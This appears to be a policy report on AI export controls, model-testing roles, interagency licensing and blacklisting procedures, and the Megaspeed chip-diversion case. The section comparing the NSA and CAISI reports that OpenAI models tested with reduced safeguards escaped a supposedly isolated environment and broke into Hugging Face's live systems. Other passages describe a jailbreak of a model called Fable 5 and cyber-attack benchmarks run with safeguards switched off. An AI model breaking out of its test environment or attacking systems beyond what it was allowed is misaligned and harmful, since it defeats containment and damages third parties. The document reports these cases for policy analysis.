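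The numbers are in an annex. A large model's core technology becomes restricted if it meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*:

- training compute of at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

The ranking would draw on tests of performance and safety, among others, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan (2026) cites in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*. A model of any size would also fall under the export ban if a company trained it on China's "core data" and then offered it as a service, while one trained on "important data" would need a licence.

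A model has to meet only one condition, so the draft covers models that a single threshold would miss. Many large models are sparse, which means they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A sparse model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, could train on 30 trillion tokens with about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model meets the parameter test. The dense model in the earlier example has a quarter of the parameters and meets only the compute threshold.

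The parameter test is the easiest to dodge, since a developer can stop just under the threshold, at 1.9 trillion parameters. Under the ranking, a model can drop out of the top ten because foreign competitors improve, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. A company planning a sale six months ahead therefore can't know whether it will need a licence. The ranking does update automatically, though, unlike fixed numbers.

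For agents, the draft sets capability thresholds in the law itself. One of Rong's examples is planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks. The 90% figure means little until the ministry also specifies the tasks. Lawyers who took part in the ministry's consultation told Yuyuan Tantian that the companies consulted now mainly want clearer operating guidance.

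Rong puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten. Most of these models have public weights, so the exclusion for public technology would largely exempt them, while the restrictions would apply fully to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. However, releasing a restricted model for the first time appears to require an automatically approved license in China, whereas American export rules do not restrict publication.

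China doesn't have a single set of definitions either, even though one ministry leads. Its technology catalogue is based on foreign trade law, while a separate regime for dual-use items is based on the Export Control Law. The two operate in parallel and only partly overlap, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Companies Going Abroad*.

American agencies should use compute to identify early which models to test. They should then base controls on who may use a model on its measured capabilities, not on compute.

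### Who owns a Singapore company

Suppose a company called Straits Compute has its headquarters in Singapore. Two Chinese companies, Alpha and Beta, own 30% and 25% of it. The founders, who live in Singapore, own the rest. Alpha and Beta are both on OFAC's blocked list and BIS's Entity List, but Straits is on neither.

OFAC's 50% rule extends sanctions to any company in which blocked parties together hold a stake of at least half, directly or indirectly (International Trade Insights, 2025). The two stakes in Straits, 30% and 25%, add up to 55%, so OFAC treats the company as blocked and American firms can't deal with it.

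BIS traditionally did not add up ownership stakes in this way. According to the law firm Fenwick, its list-based restrictions have not applied to companies just because listed parties own them, so an unlisted subsidiary could buy what its listed parent couldn't. In September 2025 BIS tried to close that gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the parents' licence requirements to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Straits would need a licence under that rule.

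BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. For now, Straits's shareholders don't trigger a licence requirement unless it is acting as a front for them. If BIS doesn't extend the suspension again, they will trigger one after that date.

The November data-centre rule depends only on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on percentages or lists. Straits has its headquarters in Singapore, and neither Alpha nor Beta has a majority. On an ordinary reading, Straits has no Chinese parent, so a data centre in Japan could rent it 1,000 H100s without triggering this control. Shipping those chips to Straits in Singapore would need a licence, but only because Singapore is now on the list of risky destinations.

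Small changes to the facts reorder the answers:

| Does the test catch the company? | Alpha (30%) and Beta (25%) are on both lists | Alpha is only on OFAC's list, Beta only on the Entity List | An unlisted Beijing company owns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50% rule | Yes, at 55% | No: only Alpha's 30% counts | No |
| Entity List, Affiliates Rule suspended (now) | No | No | No |
| Entity List, Affiliates Rule in force | Yes, at 55% | Yes, if Alpha's sanctions programme is one that the rule counts | No |
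| Headquarters test | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

None of these tests is a stricter version of another. The middle case arises because the Affiliates Rule adds up stakes across different lists, including some of OFAC's programmes, according to the risk-data company Kharon. OFAC counts only its own blocked parties. The last case is an ordinary Chinese company with a Singapore subsidiary, and neither ownership rule covers it. Although Treasury helped to write the November rule, the rule doesn't use Treasury's own 50% test.

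Kharon explains that the ownership count starts afresh at each level of a chain. If Straits owned half of a Malaysian data-centre company, OFAC would treat that company as blocked too, although Alpha and Beta's economic interest in it would be only 0.55 × 0.5 = 27.5%. Both 50% rules count ownership and ignore control, so they would not cover a company in which Alpha held 49% and no other blocked party held any, even if Alpha could appoint its whole board.

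China's temporary registration rule, which has applied since 16 October, does take control into account. A developer must register before selling a listed technology or licensing it for use abroad, and when a foreign party becomes the owner or "actual controller" of the technology's holder. The case of Manus, an AI agent company, shows why control matters to Beijing. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion or more. China's investment-review office prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. A headquarters test would have treated Manus as Singaporean from the day it moved, unless it still had a parent in China.

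Agencies' shared files also need to record "unknown" as a separate answer from "no". When the Affiliates Rule is in force, an exporter that knows of a listed shareholder but can't establish the size of its stake must get a licence before going ahead.

### A model definitions clause

In the following sample clause for the American agencies, "the coordinator" stands for whichever office or committee secretariat the government puts in charge of joint cases.

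1. Each agency uses these terms when it opens, shares or closes a case about AI access. They do not enlarge or reduce any agency's legal powers. Where a statute defines a term differently, the agency applies the statute and records both answers.
2. "Item" means a chip, a computing service, a set of model weights or a hosted model, identified by name and version. For a model, the file gives training compute and the method of counting it, total and active parameters, and capability results with safeguards on and off.
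3. "Transfer" means that someone receives hardware or a copy of the weights. "Release" means that someone learns controlled technical information. "Remote use" means that someone uses a chip or model over a network without a transfer or release.
4. "Foreign person" means an individual who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, or an organisation formed outside the United States. The file gives an individual's citizenships and location, and an organisation's headquarters and ultimate parent.
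5. "Ownership" means the percentage that each party holds at each level of a chain. The file shows the total for each restricted-party list and for all lists together. "Control" means the power to appoint most of the board or otherwise direct the organisation. The file records ownership and control separately, and marks unknown facts as unknown.
6. "End use" means what the recipient will do with the item. The file gives the evidence for it and the date on which an agency last checked.
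7. The coordinator maintains and publishes these definitions. It reviews them every six months, and within 30 days of a new statute or an agency's report that a definition has failed in a real case.
8. If two agencies describe the same facts differently, they have five working days to agree. After that the coordinator decides what goes in the shared file and notes the dissent. The Justice Department resolves disputes about what a statute means.
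9. An agency may depart from a definition if a law or court order requires it, or in an emergency. It gives the other agencies written reasons within two working days. An emergency departure ends after 30 days unless the coordinator renews it in writing.

The glossary's first paragraph matters most because, without it, lawyers at every agency would fight over each word for fear of losing jurisdiction, and a court could strike down a decision that followed the glossary instead of the statute.

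Giving the job to the coordinator avoids a conflict of interest. BIS would be the obvious alternative because it has the most experience writing technical definitions, but it could then change the definitions to win disputes. Six months is a guess at the right interval. The Diffusion Rule's threshold stayed in the regulations unused for 22 months, which was too long, while monthly changes would leave companies unable to plan. China's Commerce Ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies promptly, according to CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026), but without a deadline that promise could easily be forgotten.

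The obvious drawback is extra paperwork. An agency with a simple case, such as a blocked party trying to buy a subscription, doesn't need two sets of capability results. The coordinator could let agencies fill in only the fields relevant to their decision and leave the rest until another agency takes up the case.

### Different aims and different evidence

The Affiliates Rule is the closest the American agencies have come to a common definition of ownership, but its history is discouraging. BIS took the rule's 50% threshold from OFAC. About a month after BIS issued the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Fox Business that the government would suspend it, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The suspension followed trade talks with China, but Baker McKenzie notes that it applied to listed companies' affiliates everywhere. In September 2026 Bessent signalled that the suspension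 would be extended, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing.

OFAC's own 50% rule stayed in force throughout. The administration wanted a trade deal more than it wanted this control, and a better definition wouldn't have changed that. A duty to give written reasons would at least have put the trade-off on the record.

Agencies that use the same definitions can still reach different answers if they have different evidence. For example, Singapore's company register might list a local businessman as the owner of Beta's 25% stake in Straits, while an NSA intercept suggests that he holds it on Beta's behalf. BIS, using the register, would count 30%. The NSA would count 55%, but might be unwilling to show BIS the intercept. A common file can record the disagreement, but someone with access to both kinds of evidence still has to decide which agency is right.

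The same goes for capability. In June, officials and Anthropic could easily identify Fable 5, but they disagreed about how much the jailbreak would help an attacker, and only testing could settle that.

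## Deciding who tests models and who sets the thresholds

People who argue about who should "test" AI often have several questions in mind at once. For the Fable 5 jailbreak, these were how much it would help an attacker, how much help is too much, and whether a bank in Frankfurt should lose access to the model because of it. Testers could have settled the first question but not the other two.

### Four jobs

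| Job | Typical question | What it takes | Who does it under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a capability | How many of 41 known browser flaws can the model exploit? | Technical skill, secure computers, the developer's help | Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the test, consulting NIST |
| Setting the threshold | How many is too many? | A judgement about risks and costs | The same agencies, or the NSA Director, depending on how one reads the order |
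| Designating a model | Is this version over the threshold? | Comparing a result with the threshold | The NSA Director |
| Restricting access | Who loses the model, and on what terms? | Legal power over the transaction | Nobody: BIS and OFAC keep the powers they had |

A standards body such as NIST is well suited to testing models because it develops repeatable methods and doesn't grant or refuse licences. Its testing centre, CAISI, also has developers' consent. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Under the agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, developers may provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national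 security testing* (2026).

Companies voluntarily submit the most dangerous versions of their products for testing. They would probably be more hesitant if the testing office could also block sales. A developer could keep its agreement but submit models late, send only the version with safeguards, or stop helping testers get the best performance out of a model. The tests would then understate what the model can do.

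Many regulators both test products and set the standards for them. ABC News points out that the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. But that agency can buy cars from dealers, while CAISI relies on developers to share unreleased models. Developers may share few of them with a tester that can also restrict access. If Congress required developers to submit their models, most of this argument for separating the two jobs would disappear.

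Separating testing from threshold-setting means that the tester has to convince someone else. It won't fully reassure developers, because CAISI and BIS answer to the same Commerce Secretary and a bad result may lead to a licence requirement.

Setting the threshold requires a different kind of judgment from testing models. A low threshold catches more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones, and expertise in hacking doesn't help anyone decide how much delay to accept to prevent an attack. Officials who answer to Congress should make that choice after the testers tell them which models each possible threshold would catch.

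### The procedure in the June order

The order gave the lead agencies 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark and a threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA Director then makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The agencies must consult NIST on the benchmark, but the Federal Register text does not include it among those the Director consults.

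It is unclear whether "determination" means the threshold or the verdict on a particular model. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, also stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

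Designation has modest formal consequences. The 30-day review is voluntary, its terms protect the company's secrets, and the government and the company together choose the trusted partners who get early access. David Sacks secured the 30-day limit and voluntary participation while others pushed for mandatory testing, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

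The developer has no say in the designation itself, though. The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might never see the assessment of its own model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained of a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Koopman's complaint applies mainly to models already on sale, because the NSA can't run an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over. But a secret designation could do damage if BIS later relied on it in an is-informed letter.

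### What officials have done since

Most of what outsiders know about the unpublished framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase. During a review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to release.

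The order had asked for a threshold based on cyber capability, but "national security risks" is broader and much vaguer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by September companies still did not know how to start a review, who would see their models or what counted as covered. Officials had not let them photograph the document, so they were working from memory. One source said the definition in effect left developers to recognize a frontier model when they were making one. If that is accurate, the government has a designation procedure but no usable threshold. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit over the secrecy.

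The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models for testing, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the agency had been trying behind the scenes to slow AI work, amid alarm about encryption, and compared the effort to a secret regulatory regime. If VandeHei is right, the NSA has taken on some of the fourth job without the legal power to do it, and developers have a new reason to be careful about what they show the agency.

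The Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. Reuters reported that Lutnick had invited Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, in the spring to co-manage the centre.

CAISI has stopped publishing its research, but some of its work on testing methods is still made public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) records that in November CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first benchmark to come out of a CAISI partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes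 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Outsiders can criticise methods like these before anyone uses them to justify a decision, but they still need the results for particular models.

### NSA or CAISI?

In the June order, the White House sided with the NSA, at least on hacking. The NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent, as Horizon notes, and it can compare a model's hacking techniques with those foreign services already use. It also has secure facilities, and anyone who tests dangerous models with the safeguards off needs a very secure place to do it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment it thought was isolated. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

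In mid-2025 Kratsios also looked beyond CAISI, naming the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as bodies that could test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are strong candidates for that work because they have the expertise and the classified facilities.

OpenAI and others in industry want a civilian agency to do the evaluations and have pushed for a more central role for CAISI. CAISI already has agreements with the main developers, and it can publish methods that a foreign government or a university could check. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether a flaw the NSA found during testing would be reported or kept for use.

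Moving CAISI's staff closer to the White House weakens the argument that a civilian tester is easier to trust than a secret one, because much of the civilian tester's advantage depends on being able to publish unwelcome results. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the tech industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

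CAISI and the NSA can split the job. They already work together on the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-led testing group that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI should run the ordinary tests, write the report and deal with the developer. The NSA should run the tests that need classified targets or intelligence, and give CAISI a result it can cite. For this to work, CAISI needs more funding and a permanent head.

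The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, while leaving the final decision to government agencies. These centres don't take developers' money, and they have secure facilities and staff. But they also work for the Pentagon, so they would be less independent of agencies such as the NSA than of developers such as OpenAI.

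### A worked example: Kimi K3

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, one week after the model came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and records how far the model gets in turning it into an attack. The early stages are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Later stages are reading and writing memory at will and taking over the program's flow, and the last is running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, but it scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the month before.

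The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The network was an easy target in some ways. The testers gave the models initial access to it and made sure that there was a path to the final goal. Nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

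Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models, and these counts also come from a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and from 26% to 88% for six. The ranges overlap, so the completed attacks alone are weak evidence of a gap. The average steps and the ExploitBench results make the gap much more convincing.

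CAISI and AISI also placed the models on a common scale of cyber capability, on which scoring 400 points higher multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, raising an even chance to 91%. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while theirs are based on a wide range of tasks. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run.

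The biggest complication for a licensing officer is that the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. If an American company wants to send a closed model's weights abroad, the result without safeguards is the right one to use, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. By that result, a recipient in July would have got a model much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

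Suppose a foreign customer wants only remote access to the model. This customer would face the safeguards, so the published comparison could mislead the officer. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a hacker might get more practical help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses. The officer would need a second test with the safeguards on, including attempts to get around them.

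Neither test could show who the customer is, what they intend, or how the model would perform against a bank with a competent security team. The assessment is also of little use for deciding whether to restrict Kimi K3, because Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, and people who download them can train the model further. AISI sensibly planned to test the model again on its own tasks after the release, since the July result applies only to the model as it was then.

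### Should test results set export thresholds?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that export controls should follow from tests like these. They think compute thresholds miss many of the systems that matter in war. Ukraine's military runs models with only millions of parameters on modest chips, and a Chinese-origin dataset was built to train a model to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Thresholds aimed at giant language models would not cover either.

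Their remedy is a standing programme of public testing. CAISI would design the tests and run them on "NAIRR Secure", an isolated section of the national computing resource for AI researchers. Chip makers would have to lend new hardware for testing before they could get an export licence, and companies with large proprietary datasets would have to supply samples. Researchers would then try to build dangerous capabilities with this hardware and data. Success with less computing power than the rules assumed would trigger "an immediate update" to Commerce's thresholds.

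Much of this would improve on the present system. BIS would have evidence for its thresholds, and companies would have something specific to dispute. The condition on chip makers would also give testers some material without relying on goodwill.

The automatic trigger is a mistake, however, because somebody has to judge whether chip controls are a good response to a danger found in testing. In Gupta and Reddie's own example, testers discover that a cluster of mid-range chips can find software vulnerabilities automatically, and the threshold falls to cover those chips. But if large numbers of them are already abroad, the new threshold might burden ordinary buyers without stopping many hackers. An automatic trigger would also in effect give CAISI the power to restrict access, which could make developers less willing to cooperate with it.

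A better rule would give BIS 30 days after such a result to change the threshold or explain in writing why it won't. The agency would have to respond to the evidence but could still decide that a control wouldn't work.

Gupta and Reddie admit that a central testing programme could become a bottleneck and that developers could tune their models to the benchmark. The second risk is serious for a public test such as ExploitBench, since a developer can train on the problems. CAISI could publish the topics its tests cover but keep the questions secret, and have outside experts with security clearances check them.

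### What a test report should contain

An official who cites a test in a legal decision may have to defend it months later to people who weren't in the room. The report should give:

1. **Version.** The exact model and version, the date of the test, and whether the testers used the weights or a hosted service.
2. **Safeguards.** Results with safeguards on and off, and the methods used to get round them.
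3. **Conditions.** The tools, token limit, number of attempts and any help the model received, such as a foothold in the network.
4. **Scope.** What the test measures, and which real situations it leaves out.
5. **Uncertainty.** Raw counts as well as percentages, with a range for each. If the threshold lies inside the range, the report should call the result inconclusive.
6. **Comparison.** How models that anyone can download did under the same conditions.
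7. **Objections.** The developer's reply and any disagreement among the agencies, with an unclassified summary of any secret evidence.
8. **Expiry date.** Three months after the test, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

The Kimi K3 assessment does well on most of the technical items, but it has no expiry date. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, and Kimi K3 had passed it by late July, which supports a limit as short as three months. A restriction can stay in force after the report behind it expires, but the agency should have to repeat the test before using the results to impose or renew a restriction.

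## First design: agencies keep their powers and decide in committee

After the testers report, someone must decide whether to grant a licence, refuse it or add a name to a blacklist. The United States already makes such decisions in interagency committees, where departments vote or advise while each keeps its own legal powers. President Clinton set up the present licensing system in December 1995 with Executive Order 12981, when concerns about exports centred on machine tools and supercomputers.

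The committees handle licences tolerably well. They are worse at blacklisting companies, mainly because of who gets to start the clock.

### Ninety days for a licence

An exporter starts the process by applying to BIS. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the bureau then has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, send it back, or refer it to other departments. The regulation encourages BIS to decide alone where it can, but State, Defense and Energy may review any application unless they have waived that right for a whole category. (So may the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999. Nobody has taken it out of the text.)

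A department that wants to refuse has to give reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If it sends nothing within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, considers the departments' views and anything the applicant says in person, and then decides alone. A department that dislikes the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, then to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

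| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 | 9 | No stated consequence |
| Departments' review | State, Defense, Energy | 30 | 39 | A silent department has no objection |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, alone | 14 | 53 | No stated consequence |
| Time to appeal | Any reviewing department | 5 | 58 | The chair's decision is final |
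| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 | No stated consequence |
| Time to appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 | The committee's decision is final |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 | No stated consequence |
| Time to appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 90 | The board's decision is final |
| President | The president | No limit | | |

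The steps add up to 90 days, the overall limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. A case can take much longer, because the count pauses while the applicant answers questions, officials check a foreign buyer, or the State Department seeks assurances from another government.

Suppose Defense wants to refuse a shipment of 2,000 advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia, and the other agencies want to allow it. Defense can lose on day 53, day 69 and day 85 and still appeal to the president. But a Senate-confirmed official has to sign the first appeal, and the Secretary has to sign the later ones. These requirements are a sensible way to limit appeals, because a department will only seek the signatures for cases it cares about.

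Commerce chairs the process at every level below the president, but it can't get its way by stalling, because the exporter is waiting for an answer and the other departments know when the decision is due. Those departments can't stall either, because a department that doesn't respond loses its say in the decision.

The system fits AI less well in two respects. A fully contested case takes about as long as the results of a test of a model's hacking ability stay useful, so the evidence might be out of date by the time the case reaches the president. The reviewing departments also have no specialist group to consult on AI or advanced computing, although the regulation provides for four groups on other subjects: missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing satellites. The simplest fix would be to add a fifth group in which CAISI and the NSA explain test results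 to the licensing officers.

### How a name gets onto the Entity List

Companies don't apply to go on the Entity List, so no outsider triggers the time limit for a decision. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives the decision to the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy "and, where appropriate, the Treasury". Commerce chairs the committee.

Any member can propose a name by sending it to the chair, who circulates it to the others. The members must vote within 30 days of circulation unless they all agree to wait. The chair has a duty to circulate the proposal but no deadline for doing so, which is a weakness because the chair could hold it back indefinitely without missing a date set by the regulation.

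Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so restrictions are easier to impose than to relax. The same is true for "validated end-users", trusted foreign companies that can receive certain items without a licence for each shipment. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to grant that status but needs only a majority to withdraw it.

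The unanimity rule can be overridden, though. Any member that loses a vote can appeal to the same higher bodies that hear licence disputes, and those bodies decide by majority. If four members want to take a company off the list and one refuses, the four can appeal and win, so a department can keep a company on the list by itself only if no other member appeals.

After a vote to list, the chair passes the decision to BIS, which drafts the notice for publication. The committee's decision counts as every department's consent, so nobody can reopen the question during the usual review of new regulations. But here, too, BIS has no deadline.

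The committee can also decide to inform one company privately instead of publishing a rule, in which case the committee's chair prepares the is-informed letter. BIS therefore had an interagency route for such letters when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but by Kessler's account nobody used it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that supplies computing power and advertises its partnership with Nvidia. People often confuse two accusations against it. One is that it illegally moved advanced Nvidia chips into China, which would violate export controls. The other is that it rented Chinese customers the use of chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. BIS did not require a license for such rentals before November 2026, so they would not have been violations merely because the customers were Chinese.

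The investigation began before the scandal. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened it in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

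Accounts of what happened next differ. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Kessler (Wu, 2026, *Commerce and Justice Publish Progress of Megaspeed Investigation*). Commerce officials replied that the senior official in question had not interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia (Huang Chun-kai, 2026, *US Turns Megaspeed Case Into Criminal Investigation*). A more innocent explanation is that the Justice Department requested the pause (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*). Prosecutors often want other agencies to stand back from a criminal case.

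The affair became front-page news in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the 12th over a relationship with Alice Huang, who had by then left Megaspeed. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went on CNBC and blamed Commerce for the delay in blacklisting the company. "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favoured it for months, he said, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. (USTR is the US Trade Representative.)

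Commerce did not immediately answer Bessent. Three days later, the two departments issued the joint statement to correct "inaccurate information". They credited the investigation to Commerce and pointed to 17 people charged with smuggling chips under this administration, but did not mention the Entity List. Commerce has therefore publicly answered the charge that it shut down an investigation, but it has not explained why it took so long to list the company.

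On 23 November BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal options.

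The committee listed the companies because it found a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is not a finding of guilt. That wording comes almost straight from the legal test for the Entity List, which requires reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company poses such a risk, so it reveals little about how strong the evidence was. BIS didn't identify any chips that had reached China. Megaspeed had said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The American and Singaporean investigations were still going on when BIS listed Megaspeed (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*), and no one had announced criminal charges.

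### Was there a vote?

The notice attributes the listing to the End-User Review Committee, which can add a company only by majority vote, so formally the committee did decide, at least by the end. But BIS has not published the date or tally of that vote, and there is no public evidence that the committee voted during the months of delay.

Not all the supporters Bessent listed can be counted as committee votes, because the Trade Representative has no seat and Treasury has one only "where appropriate". State and Defense are full members. He didn't mention Energy, the only other full member.

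If Treasury had a vote, Bessent's side had three of the five votes and Commerce would have lost. Without Treasury, his side had two of four and needed Energy. If Energy had sided with Commerce, the tie would have sent the case up to the assistant secretaries. Treasury isn't a regular member at that level or on the cabinet board, because listing disputes use the same bodies as licence disputes. Whether Treasury's seat was "appropriate" could therefore have decided the case.

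Several things could have held up the listing:

- No member formally proposed it. In that case State and Defense share the blame, since either could have done so on any working day.
- A member proposed it, and the chair didn't circulate the proposal.
- The committee agreed to postpone the vote. This is hard to square with Bessent's account, because State and Defense would both have had to consent.
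- The committee voted for the listing, and BIS didn't publish it.

Bessent's remark about the pen fits the second and fourth explanations best, but it doesn't prove either. Under the second, the other departments could not have appealed, because the regulation lets a member appeal only when it is dissatisfied with the outcome of a vote, and there would have been no vote. Their only recourse would have been for a cabinet secretary to complain to the president or, as happened, to CNBC.

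The slow handling of Megaspeed may reflect a general reluctance to list companies. By July, BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone to the Entity List, while the administration was pursuing a trade deal with China. Such reluctance is a matter of policy, and committee votes might not have changed it.

Bessent also had his own power to act, since OFAC can sanction a foreign company without asking Commerce. But OFAC would have needed a suitable sanctions programme, and the diversion of chips to China doesn't obviously fit any existing one. Sanctions would also have cut Megaspeed off from the dollar, a much heavier penalty than losing access to American technology.

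### The rule that Treasury wrote

Two days after Bessent complained that Commerce controlled the drafting, BIS released its rule on overseas data centres and credited Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls this "Bessent's Commerce coup" and describes the rule as the biggest technology-control move of Trump's second term.

The rule requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies and for five high-risk countries. It also gives chip designers in restricted places fewer ways to show a foundry that their designs fall outside the controls on AI chips.

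Exporters and data centres also have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse status under American export rules. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, with no role for Treasury, which supposedly wrote the rule.

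The End-User Review Committee could not settle any of this, because it makes final decisions only about its lists. It can only recommend other changes to the export regulations. A general rule goes through the ordinary interagency review, where the White House can influence the text much more.

In the same week, Treasury couldn't get one company onto a list but could, by BIS's account, write a major regulation. Its legal powers were the same in both cases, so the difference was most likely that the National Security Council, and so presumably the president, supported the rule. The Megaspeed scandal also helped, because it had just made it embarrassing for Commerce to resist tighter controls.

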